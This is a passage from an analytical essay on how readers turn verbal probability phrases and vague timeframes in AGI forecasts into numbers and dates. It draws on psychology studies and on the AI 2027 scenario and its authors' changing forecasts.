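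She may also prefer the early date because it is more interesting. In the last experiments of the 2023 study, people judged extreme and middle predictions equally correct, but found the middle ones more useful and the extreme ones more interesting. An organisation whose newsletter competes with other emails for a donor's attention is obviously tempted to be interesting, though the participants were judging everyday predictions, not appeals for money.

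A more charitable account of writers assumes that they want readers to understand them. A writer considers how readers interpret each phrase and picks the one that will bring them closest to her number. For 10%, she would write "remote chance" or even "unlikely" rather than "could". She would keep "could" for probabilities around 40%, which in our forecaster's case means dates from about 2031 to 2033. Readers who expected this of her would take "could" to mean about 40% and be roughly right. The break-even calculation would still hold, but writers would stay close to the break-even point, so the errors would be small.

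The completion experiments count against this account, at least for "possible" and "can", since people readily used both words for outcomes that occurred 5 or 10% of the time. The experiment with two blanks fits the account better. The account also assumes that the writer's only aim is to convey a probability. Someone who writes "AGI could arrive by 2028" may want to convey that 2028 is not absurd, or that a 10% chance is too high to ignore. Readers can understand both points and still come away with the wrong probability.

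Published AI messages can't show which account is right, because sentences like OpenAI's "could arrive this decade" don't state the probability the writer had in mind. Someone would have to ask the writers for their probabilities, preferably before showing them how readers interpret the words.

### "Plausible" without a number

There is little evidence that readers take "plausible" to mean any particular probability, though it looks like another word for a middling one. Large surveys of how readers translate the word into a percentage are hard to find. The word belongs more to scenario planning, in which organisations prepare for several different futures. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* presents an experiment in which participants give two extreme values for an outcome, with some asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and others for "surprising"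 ones. Practitioners of the method assume that "plausible" gets people to think beyond the probable. If they are right, the word covers outcomes that a forecaster would hesitate to call probable, but an experiment of this design measures how far out people place the values, not what percentage they have in mind.

People who call an AI outcome "plausible" or "possible" may not have a percentage in mind. Some people in AI safety use "plausible" to describe their own reasoning. They call an outcome plausible if they can picture it and would not find it especially surprising, and merely possible if they hadn't pictured it but nothing they firmly believe rules it out. To turn either judgment into a probability, they would also have to consider how many other scenarios they find equally unsurprising, how far to trust their imagination, and how much weight to give to experts who disagree with them.

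A writer may call a future plausible because she can imagine it, without estimating how likely it is. Suppose she can easily imagine five futures: AGI by 2030, AGI in the early 2030s, AGI in the 2040s, a long technical stall, and an international ban that holds. She may honestly call each of them plausible. At most one can happen, so their probabilities add up to no more than 100% and average no more than 20%. If she thinks of five more, and still at most one of the ten can happen, the average falls to 10% or less, though she finds AGI by 2030 just as plausible as before.

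A story in which AI systems automate most programming in 2027, then speed up AI research and reach AGI in 2029 is easier to picture than the claim that AGI arrives in 2029. But the story can't be more probable than the claim, because every future that fits the story also fits the claim. A vivid scenario can therefore make AGI by 2030 seem more plausible to a writer without giving her a good reason to raise her probability by as much.

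If the writer has no number in mind, W(d) doesn't exist and the overstatement can't be calculated. Kent's colleagues had a lesser problem, because each of them had odds in mind but they had never compared them. If a reader asked our writer what she meant, she would make up a number on the spot, which might be a good estimate but would not be what she had been trying to express.

Most readers can't tell how a writer is using "plausible". A donor may well treat the word as a probability, since he needs one to decide what to fund. He could read it as "probable enough to plan for" or as "not ridiculous", but a writer who uses it to describe her reasoning means only "not ridiculous".

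Adding "plausibly" to "could" ought to strengthen the claim, because an event can be possible without being plausible. But readers may just as easily take the two words as two hedges and lower their estimate. The 40% for "could happen" is therefore a poor guide to how people read "could plausibly arrive by 2030", and it would be unwise to set the break-even point for that phrase at any particular figure.

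### The same number, a different decision

Even if every reader understood exactly the probability the writer intended, her choice of words could still affect what they do. This is because probability phrases differ in directionality, which is whether they draw attention to the event happening or to it not happening. In a study by Juanchich and colleagues, Norwegian students gave "not certain" an average of 48.1%, nearly the same as "possible". But "It is possible that Blacky will win the race" encourages readers to think of reasons the horse might win, while "It is not certain" encourages them to think of reasons it might lose.

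Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun tested in 1999 whether this affects decisions. They asked people whether they would recommend a medical treatment and varied only the description of its chances. Juanchich (2024), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a talk that shares its title with Teigen's review, gives the results:

| Description of the treatment's chance of working | Would recommend it |
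|---|---|
| "a possibility" | 91% |
| "a 30–35% chance" | 58% |
| "quite uncertain" | 32% |

The positive phrase led to nearly three times as many recommendations as the negative one, and the numerical version fell between them. If readers attach about the same probability to both phrases, as Juanchich presents the case, the difference in recommendations comes from the direction of the wording. People presumably wanted the treatment to work, so a possibility of success was a reason to try it. For someone who fears AGI, "a possibility of AGI by 2030" would instead be a reason to take precautions, as a possibility of a flood would be.

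Our forecaster has the same choice. At 28%, she can honestly write "there is a possibility of AGI by 2030" or "AGI by 2030 is quite uncertain". A foundation might fund an urgent project after reading the first sentence and wait after reading the second, even if its trustees wrote down 28% both times. The overstatement, R(d) − W(d), would be zero in each case, so an experiment that only asked readers for a number would not detect the difference in their decisions.

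Writers choose a phrase's direction partly in response to what someone else has just said. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, cite a study in which people described a 30% probability. They tended to call it "unlikely" if the previous speaker had estimated 50%, and "a chance" if the estimate had been 10%. An AI safety group that mostly argues with sceptics will therefore tend to write "a chance" or "a possibility". The same group would probably write "unlikely" if it were arguing with people who expect AGI next year.

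The 2025 study examines the phrase that best matched the forecaster's 20% in Kucharski's quiz. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tells its writers to use negative terms such as "unlikely" for low probabilities. Juanchich, Teigen and their colleagues compared such terms with positive alternatives in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one experiment, 481 UK residents read climate forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "a small possibility".

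| | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Completed the phrase with a value outside the range of the models | 60% | 11% |

"Unlikely" conveyed the slightly higher probability, yet nearly everyone explained it with a reason why the event might not happen. Most people also used it for a rise in sea level that none of the climate models had produced. Misreading the graph doesn't explain this, because the 86% who correctly answered all three questions about it chose such values as often as everyone else. This is the extremity effect again, extended to values outside the models' range. It also helps explain Kent's worry that an analyst who calls a 30% chance "unlikely" sounds as if he is dismissing it.

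"A small possibility" seems a reasonable solution to his problem. Readers took it to mean about 20%, and it kept their attention on the event. If people read the phrase as they do in climate forecasts, a forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2029 could use it without inflating her number or seeming to dismiss the prospect. Other positive wordings may work less well. When the researchers tested "a small probability", 43% of participants explained it with a reason the event might not happen, compared with 21% for "a small possibility".

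The evidence that such wording changes how people feel or act is more mixed. The 2025 paper describes an earlier computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate an area when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". But in the paper's fifth experiment, 802 people were about equally concerned whether they read that warming of 3 °C was "unlikely", had "a small probability", had "a 10–33% probability" or was "likely" not to happen. In the sixth, which had 873 people, concern was higher after "a small probability" than after "unlikely", for both temperature and winter rain. The landslide game is closer to a donor's position, because its players had to make a decision.

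The fifth experiment also asked how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with the forecast. The average answer was 42 for "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for the numerical range. The reversed wording, "likely that global warming will not reach 3 °C", got 40. Juanchich, Teigen and their colleagues treat this as a reason to prefer positive phrases, which makes sense for projections that rest on a large body of shared evidence. But AI forecasters disagree by decades. A donor who reads "a small possibility of AGI by 2030" and assumes most experts agree has been misled about the experts, even if he understands the forecaster's probability correctly.

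## How readers turn "this decade" and "a few years" into dates

In the break-even calculation, the forecaster names a year. Messages to donors more often say "this decade" or "within a few years", so the reader has to supply the year as well as the probability. The table shows what the forecaster believes under several readings of three common phrases, counting from December 2026.

| Phrase | Reader takes it to end in | Her probability of AGI by then |
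|---|---|---|
| "a few years" | 2028 (two years) | 10% |
| "a few years" | 2029 (three years) | 20% |
| "a few years" | 2031 (five years) | 34% |
| "this decade" | 2029 | 20% |
| "this decade" | 2030 | 28% |
| "within a decade" | 2036 | 52% |

The three readings of "a few years" are all reasonable, but they are illustrations, not survey results. If the forecaster writes "a 20% chance of AGI within a few years" and means three, a reader who assumes two overstates her two-year forecast by 10 points, and a reader who assumes five understates her five-year forecast by 14. The errors are largest where her cumulative probability rises fastest. Confusing 2028 with 2029 changes the probability by 10 points, while confusing 2035 with 2036 changes it by only 2.

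"This decade" and "within a decade" are easy to mix up, though the first ends in three or four years and the second in ten. If a forecaster writes that AGI has a 52% chance of arriving within a decade and a donor remembers it as "this decade", the donor overstates her probability for this decade by 24 to 32 points.

The time left in "this decade" shrinks every year, but readers who don't check when a text was written count "the next few years" from the day they read it. For example, a December 2023 prediction of AGI in "the next three years" means by December 2026. Someone who reads it in December 2026 and counts from that day would expect AGI by December 2029.

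Even an exact period can change meaning when someone paraphrases it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, on "a reasonable chance" that a disaster "in six months" kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine then calls the idea that an overthrow "could happen this coming May" an outlier. "In six months" can mean at any time up to May or in May, but the paraphrase keeps only the second meaning.

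The date a reader pictures may also depend on the probability stated with it. Cheryl Wakslak's 2012 research found that people expect unlikely events to happen further away in time and space than likely ones. If this applies to AI, a donor who reads "a small possibility of AGI within a few years" will tend to picture five years rather than two. He would then attach the low probability to a later date than the writer meant, which would work against overstatement. If the writer called AGI "likely" within a few years, the same tendency would lead him to picture an earlier date. Naming a year leaves much less room for this effect, since "by 2028" rules out 2031.

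### The most likely year

Naming a year brings a different problem. The forecaster gives 2029 a 10% chance, more than any other year. If she writes that AGI will "most likely" arrive in 2029, readers may well think she considers arrival that year likely.

Surveys usually put "likely" at around 70%, but they mostly ask about events that either happen or don't. *What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) reports six studies, with 2,228 participants, about quantities that can take many values, such as the cost of a road. Participants used "likely" for the values around the peak of the distribution, even when the probability of those values was small.

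In the first three studies, participants saw the projected costs of a Norwegian highway as a bell-shaped curve or a set of bars. One group filled in the range of "likely" costs and another the range of "most likely" costs. If "likely" means at least 60%, the first range should be wide, and the second could be as narrow as a single bar. In the first study, both ranges averaged about £45 million. In the third, the researchers printed a percentage above every bar. Of the 43 people who gave only the middle bar as the "likely" range, ten put its probability at the printed 15 or 16%, and most put it above 50%.

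Weak graph-reading skills don't seem to explain this, since people's scores on a short graph-reading test were unrelated to the width of their ranges. People did better when they gave ranges for both phrases, and 59% made the "likely" range wider, but newsletter readers seldom see the two phrases side by side.

In the fourth study, the researchers chose the slices of the graph themselves. Some participants called each slice "likely" or "not likely", and others estimated its probability.

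| Cost of the road | Actual share of the graph | Called it "likely" | Average estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below £80 million | 17% | 24% | 31% |
| £100–110 million (the peak) | 15% | 88% | 55% |
| Above £130 million | 18% | 28% | 37% |

The peak was the least probable of the three slices, but the only one that most people called likely. The fifth study found a similar preference with forecasts of sea level and COVID-19 infections. In a smaller test with 72 Norwegian students, three quarters called the peak "probable", but nearly as many called the upper tail probable, perhaps because they expected public projects to run over budget.

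The sixth study is closest to an AI timeline because its distribution was lopsided. It used exam scores from 1 to 8, with 7 the most common. A quarter of the students had scored 7, and 65% of participants called that score "likely". Another quarter had scored between 1 and 4, but only 20% of participants called a score in that range "likely". Slightly more participants, 72%, called the median score of 6 "likely" than called 7 "likely". Those two scores are adjacent, but the forecaster's most likely year and her median year are six years apart, so it is hard to say which of her years people would call likely if they saw her chart.

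These participants all had a graph, as the forecaster does, but two groups in the second study had only words, like the forecaster's readers. The researchers told them that experts had called costs between £90 million and £120 million "likely" or "most likely", and asked what probability the experts meant. The average answers were 71% for "likely" and 75% for "most likely". On the graph, the £90 million to £120 million range had a probability of about 42%.

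If a donor reads "AGI will most likely arrive in 2029" in the same way, he will think the forecaster gives that single year a 75% chance. Her probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2029, which includes the two earlier years, is 20%, so he overstates her forecast by at least 55 points. This extrapolates from the price of a road to the arrival of AGI. Some readers would surely doubt that anyone could be so confident about one year and would make a smaller error.

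The most likely period also depends on how the forecaster divides up the future. Her most likely single year for AGI is 2029. In five-year blocks, she gives 34% to 2027–2031, 18% to 2032–2036 and 48% to everything later, including never. A colleague who looked only at these three figures could report that she thinks the most likely outcome is AGI after 2036 or never.

### The year in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI timeline of recent years, has a most likely year in its title. Published in April 2025, it is a detailed story in which AI companies automate programming in 2027 and the resulting AI speeds up AI research until it produces superintelligence within about a year. In one of the story's two endings, AI systems kill almost all humans in 2030. In the other, a short slowdown lets the leading company build AI that stays on humanity's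 side. The foreword calls the scenario both the team's "best guess" and "one of many possible futures".

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained the choice of 2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team began the first draft in early 2024, when lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027. His median had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. They kept 2027 because they all still considered it one of the most likely years or close to it. The year in the title was therefore one author's median at first and roughly the team's mode by publication.

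Lifland also told AXRP that the team wanted the scenario to be "as plausible as possible" for its level of detail, but he admitted that many of the details were unlikely. For example, the specific goals of the story's AI systems had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. The team wrote two endings partly to keep readers from thinking it was more confident in a single outcome than it was.

That precaution evidently wasn't enough. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year" at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, shows how much longer. It lists two authors' medians for AGI, which they define roughly as AI that at least matches top human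 experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When the note was published, "somewhat longer" meant one year for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland. A reader who pictured a few months would have underestimated both gaps.

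The project wrote the post because it believed that the press had misreported the changes. It objected to articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*. It complained that some implied the authors had been confident about 2027, and that several compared the old modal year with a new median or attributed to Kokotajlo a date that came from Lifland's settings in the team's forecasting model. This is the authors' side of the dispute. In the discussion under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of them reported that the team had contacted each publication and that only one had replied, denying any error.

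At least one of the headlines is wrong. *Inc* announced that an expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", but the headline writer moved the catastrophe to the year in the scenario's title. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2027, and humanity dies in only one of the endings, in 2030.

Comparing a mode with a median is a subtler mistake. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of two to three years. A reporter who starts from his mode, 2027, adds another year to the delay. A reporter who quoted the hypothetical forecaster's mode in January and her median in June could write that she had pushed AGI back from 2029 to 2035, even though she hadn't changed her mind.

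Reporters share the blame with the AI Futures Project, which conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or new mode very prominently. The title also contained a year, and the foreword described the scenario as a best guess and gave "predictive accuracy" as the goal, which encouraged people to read the year as a prediction. Choosing such a year can be reasonable, because a substantial chance of an early date is worth warning people about even if it is below 50%, but the project could have printed that chance beside the year.

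During 2026, the forecasts moved back towards the year in the title. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is defined there as AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the team's timelines slightly again in August. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, had the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

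In the body of the post, all the authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher "will likely arrive at some point in 2027", assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. This milestone is roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The title leaves out the "likely", the assumption and the milestone.

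Lifland had never considered 2027 this likely, but "after all" also suggests that the authors have returned to an old position. When *AI 2027* came out, his median was 2030 even for the easier milestone of a superhuman coder. At that time 2027 was only more likely than any other year, and now it is considered likely. A reader who took the original title as a confident prediction has no way to notice that change.

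Others read the November post as a claim of more than 50%, and some disagreed with it. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He also worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than only a possibility. Mother Jones handled the same uncertainty well by quoting Kokotajlo's "in 2027 after all" but adding that even in AI safety circles, the consensus was that the most extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

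The authors' 2027 forecast is itself disputed. Their update relies on an estimate by the research group METR that Anthropic's AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real capabilities lag far behind such forecasts.

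### What "a two-year timeline" means

People who follow AI closely often shorten all this to a number of years, as in "she has a two-year timeline". Koby Lewis wrote the LessWrong post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* after being "a bit confused about what people meant". According to PulseAugur's automated summary, *AI experts clarify AGI timeline definitions, favoring median over mean*, Lewis notes that speakers often don't specify whether they mean the expected value, the median or another percentile. The table gives the forecaster's answer for each, along with her mode.

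| What "timeline" refers to | Her year | She has a … timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2028 | two-year |
| Mode | 2029 | three-year |
| 25th percentile | 2030 | four-year |
| Median | 2035 | nine-year |
| Mean | undefined | – |

The mean fails because she thinks AGI may never arrive, and no number of years can stand for "never" in an average. She could average only the futures in which AGI does arrive, but the result would depend heavily on her vaguest beliefs. For example, she might give "never" 10% and the years after 2036 the other 38%. With the same probabilities for the next ten years, her mean would be about 2043 if those late arrivals averaged 2060, and about 2060 if they averaged 2100.

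In the post, Lewis prefers the median or another percentile, which avoids this problem, but it only helps the listener if the speaker names the percentile. A student who hears that the forecaster has a two-year timeline and assumes it is her median will think she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, when she gives it 10%.

### Stating a range instead of a year

In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues against stating a timeline as a single year. Well-informed experts disagree by decades, so he considers it unreasonable for anyone to rule out most of their dates. Many of these experts are also very uncertain themselves, even those known for expecting AGI soon.

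Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, whose forecast at the time peaked in 2028, only a year after the date in the title of *AI 2027*. He gave AGI a 27% chance of arriving by then, and his median was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10%, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord doubts that any single number can summarise this forecast. He writes that if Kokotajlo said "4 years", almost everyone would take it to mean between three and five. They would miss both the 10% chance of AGI within a year and the 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away.

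He adds that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. Both remarks are his own observations from talking to many audiences about AI, and he cites no experiment for either. If he is right, readers treat a forecaster's median date as a deadline, even though the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the date will pass without AGI.

Such a reader differs from the forecaster in more than how soon he expects AGI. The table shows an extreme case, in which he takes a year to mean that year plus or minus one and is certain that AGI will arrive within those three years. The last two columns show R(d) − W(d) in percentage points.

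| By the end of | Her number | She names 2029, her mode | She names 2035, her median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | −4 | −4 |
| 2030 | 28% | +72 | −28 |
| 2033 | 43% | +57 | −43 |
| 2036 | 52% | +48 | +48 |

If she names her mode, he greatly overestimates her forecast from 2030 on. If she names her median, he expects nothing to happen until 2034 and misses the 28% chance by 2030, which may be what she most wants to warn him about. Real readers are less certain than he is, so their errors would be smaller, but probably in the same directions.

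Giving a broad range would correct both errors. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears a proper explanation of Kokotajlo's forecast and concludes that AGI could come next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038, so he can agree both with people who stress that AI could transform the world within a few years and with those who reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely.

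A drawback of a wide interval is that people can choose the part they like. Ord expects many government ministers to do this, and compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A donor who is already alarmed could as easily pick the early end. Neither could tell from the interval that Kokotajlo thinks arrival by 2030 is about as likely as arrival after 2030.

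The forecaster would also struggle to write an 80% interval. Hers would begin in 2028, because she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of that year. But if she thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AGI never comes, the interval has no last year that she could give donors. It would be more useful to say that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2035. A student choosing a five-year doctorate could then see that she might well finish it before AGI arrives but shouldn't count on it.

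## How the stakes, the source and prior beliefs shift the reading

Readers give the same phrase different numbers depending on the subject, whereas the calculations so far have used one typical number for each phrase, such as 40% for "could happen". Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, asked professional weather forecasters to interpret probability phrases in medical situations. The forecasters already had an official meaning for "chance", which could only stand for 30, 40 or 50% in American rain forecasts. On average, they took it to mean 39% when it was about a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, but 18% when it was about life-threatening effects from a flu shot. Budescu and Wallsten (1995), who report these averages in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, review several influences that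 could produce such a gap, and most of them apply to messages about AI.

### What readers think is normal

The first influence is the base rate, meaning how often an event of that kind happens, or how often the reader thinks it does. Sprained ankles are common and life-threatening reactions to flu shots are rare, but the reactions are also much worse, so the forecasters' answers can't show whether frequency or severity mattered.

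A second experiment dealt with this problem by giving students pairs of forecasts about similar events. The events in each pair differed only in how common a separate group had judged them to be. For example, people give "probable" a higher number when it describes snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October. Across nine phrases, readings averaged more than 11 percentage points higher for the more common event. The effect was strong for "possible" and "likely" but much weaker for low phrases such as "improbable".

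Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox thought that readers were taking some kind of average of the phrase's usual meaning and the base rate. In symbols,

R = w·m + (1 − w)·b,

where R is the reader's number, m is what the phrase means to him on its own, b is the base rate he has in mind, and w is the weight he gives to the phrase. Suppose two readers both take "a serious chance" to mean 60% on its own and give the phrase a weight of three quarters. If one thinks that such events happen 2% of the time, he ends up at about 46%. If the other thinks they happen half the time, he ends up at about 58%. The weight is invented, but it gives a gap of 12 points, close to the average in the experiment.

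Shapiro and Wallsten found the base-rate effect again in 1994, with a wider range of events. The same people judged the base rates and interpreted the phrases, so the researchers could look at each person separately. They suspected that the averaging came partly from pooling everyone's answers. Relatively few people seemed to use the base rate when they read a low-probability phrase. So the formula may describe an audience better than it describes any one member.

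AGI has no agreed base rate, because it has never arrived and there is no obvious class of similar events to count, so readers have to supply their own. A student who has watched AI systems pass one test after another may feel that big advances come every few months. An older trustee may remember technologies that were always said to be ten years away. Neither is being careless, and both might give the same number for "a serious chance of rain", but they will probably give different numbers for "a serious chance of AGI".

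How a reader divides up the possibilities may matter too. Budescu and Wallsten describe experiments in which "even chance" fitted 50% best when there were two possible outcomes, but 25% when there were four. A reader who asks only whether AGI will arrive this decade is considering two outcomes. A reader who asks whether it will arrive this decade, next decade, later or never is considering four, and may think 30% is high enough to count as "a serious chance".

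Context still has some influence when a forecast uses a number instead of a phrase. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% – right?*, gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked how certain the events seemed. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, describe one of the experiments, in which a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. People who thought the traveller was going to Calcutta tended to call this "somewhat unlikely", while those who thought the destination was Honolulu tended to call it "quite unlikely". When they later tried to recall the percentage, the Calcutta group remembered a higher one. Similarly, how likely AGI seems to a donor who reads "a 20% chance of AGI by 2029" could depend on how plausible he already found the idea.

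### When the outcome is terrible

Much of the writing about AI risk concerns human extinction or the loss of control over society, so it matters whether readers interpret a phrase as a different probability when the event is worse. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, separated the severity of an event from its base rate and found that both affected how people interpreted the phrases. In one of their experiments, people judged what probability a doctor had in mind when he described, for example, "a slight chance" of warts, a stomach ulcer or skin cancer. On average, they inferred higher probabilities for more severe conditions, which researchers call the severity effect.

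The effect of severity was less consistent than the average suggests. According to Patt and Schrag, people at first gave lower numbers for more serious conditions, presumably because serious illnesses are usually rarer. After the researchers told them that the conditions were equally common, their numbers rose with severity up to a point, then fell once the conditions became life-threatening. This makes the effect harder to apply to AI catastrophe, which is far more severe than skin cancer. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor base rate explained.

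They suggested that people pay more attention to higher probabilities when an event is severe, and called this a "worry effect". On this account, the thought of cancer frightens people, and their fear makes a high number seem more fitting.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, proposed instead that readers take politeness into account. People often use probability words to soften something unpleasant. Someone who tells a colleague that he is "possibly" mistaken may be sure that he is. A patient who hears that he will "possibly" go deaf may therefore suspect that the doctor knows more than she is saying. The worse the news, the more reason she has to be tactful.

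To test this, the researchers asked French adults to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and separately that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. For each condition, participants rated how well each of ten percentages, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor had used the word because she was unsure or to break the news tactfully. The researchers excluded the 131 people who considered insomnia the worse news, leaving 810. The percentages in the first three rows below are the average best-fitting probabilities.

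| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 59% | 67% |
| Those who thought the doctor was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| Those who thought the doctor was being tactful | 71% | 74% |
| Share who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |

Deafness raised the reading by 8 points overall, but hardly changed it among people who agreed about the doctor's reason for saying "possibly". The 295 participants who thought she was unsure about both conditions gave average readings of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. They also considered deafness the worse news, so if worry alone raised the readings, theirs should have been higher for deafness.

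This is good evidence for the politeness explanation, but participants gave their numbers before judging why the doctor said "possibly". Someone who had already given deafness 80%, for whatever reason, might then have decided that the doctor was being tactful, because "possibly" is an odd word for 80%. An experimenter could rule this out by telling participants in advance why the doctor chose the word.

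Later work supports the general idea that readers correct for tact. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* reports that people who took a speaker to be polite or cautious raised their estimates of how likely bad outcomes were, because they thought the speaker was playing the probability down. Sirota and Juanchich (2012), in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, extended the idea to percentages, so a reader may also suspect that a doctor who says "30%" is being gentle. Nearly all of this research looked at hearers, though, who can be wrong about how much speakers soften bad news.

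Not every study finds a severity effect. In a 1991 study, cancer patients responded in much the same way to a phrase about a side effect of blood transfusion whether it was illness or death. Another study from that year found that some phrases implied lower probabilities when the outcome was more severe, but Budescu and Wallsten point out that this could be a base-rate effect, since severe complications tend to be rarer. In 2011, Harris and Corner tried to rule this out by varying an event's severity without changing how common it was. They found that people still took the phrases to mean higher probabilities when the event was more severe.

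The politeness explanation doesn't transfer easily to a newsletter about AI. A doctor telling a patient about the patient's deafness has a delicate conversation to manage, but an organisation writing to 50,000 subscribers about extinction is hardly giving any of them personal news. Readers could still think the organisation is holding back. AI researchers who want serious people to listen have a reason not to sound hysterical, and a reader who knows this may take "a serious chance" as the most they dare to say in public. He will then read the phrase as a higher probability, as the patients did. A reader who thinks the organisation has an incentive to sound alarming will read it as a lower one.

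### When the writer wants to be believed

A fundraiser gains if a frightening forecast brings in donations, and a recruiter gains if it persuades a student to change career. A reader who notices this can discount the message, assuming the writer chose a stronger phrase than her belief justifies. He can also trust it, either because he thinks she is honest or because her concern seems like evidence that the danger is probable.

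Patt and Schrag's own experiment tested something close to discounting. They divided 152 science students at Boston University among four versions of a survey. Half played television weather forecasters, who had to describe in words a 10% chance of either a devastating hurricane hitting the Boston area or early snow flurries. "Unlikely" was the most common choice for both, but more students picked stronger terms, such as "medium likelihood" and "likely", for the hurricane. The other half played viewers who heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Their most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the flurries.

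The severe event got the lower reading, the opposite of the usual severity effect. Patt and Schrag's explanation is that forecasters exaggerate the likelihood of dangerous events, and viewers expect this and correct for it. They find the result reassuring because the exaggeration and the correction roughly cancel out. A skilled fundraiser and an experienced donor could reach a similar understanding, in which he correctly takes her "a serious chance" to mean 20%.

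Nobody asked the viewers what they thought of the forecaster's motives, so the experiment doesn't show that they were correcting for exaggeration. Harris and Corner objected that the hurricane and the flurries could also differ in base rate. Viewers who thought such a hurricane was rarer would give it a lower number without suspecting the forecaster of exaggerating. A forecaster who exaggerates a hurricane wants people to board up their windows, but a charity that exaggerates a risk may want readers' money, which gives them a better reason to be suspicious.

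The evidence on trust comes from a more distant topic, pandemic flu. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how two groups of experts estimated, in October 2005, the chance that pandemic flu would start to spread efficiently. Most of the public health experts put it at around 10%, while a group of technology experts, who were outsiders to the subject, gave higher figures. According to the article, the technology experts had seen how worried the public health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. But the public health experts also expected about 15% of those infected to die, which makes even a 10% chance worrying.

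The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Someone may give up a well-paid job to work on AI safety because she thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster, and an acquaintance may conclude from the sacrifice that she thinks disaster is probable. The flu estimates don't show that people reason this way, because the outsiders may have had other grounds for their figures and were giving their own beliefs rather than saying what the public health experts meant.

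Discounting therefore has somewhat more direct support, because the viewers in Boston were interpreting a phrase. But neither study involved a speaker who stood to gain personally. The politeness research gives firmer support to a more general point, that readers ask themselves why a speaker chose a word, and their answer can shift the probability they assign to it by 15 or 20 points. A donor's view of a fundraiser's motives could easily matter as much.

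Readers who distrust a speaker don't always change the number they attach to her phrase. One donor may think, "She says a serious chance, but she really believes 10%", and another, "She honestly believes 60%, but people in her position always do". Only the first has lowered the number, but both might refuse to give, so we can't tell from their donations which of them has misread her.

### What readers already believe

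Readers' opinions about the subject also affect what they think a probability phrase means. When members of the public put percentages on the probability phrases in the IPCC's climate reports, their answers were related to their political ideology and their beliefs about climate change. This case is clearer than most because the IPCC publishes a probability range for each phrase, yet two people with different politics could still read the same sentence and come away with different numbers.

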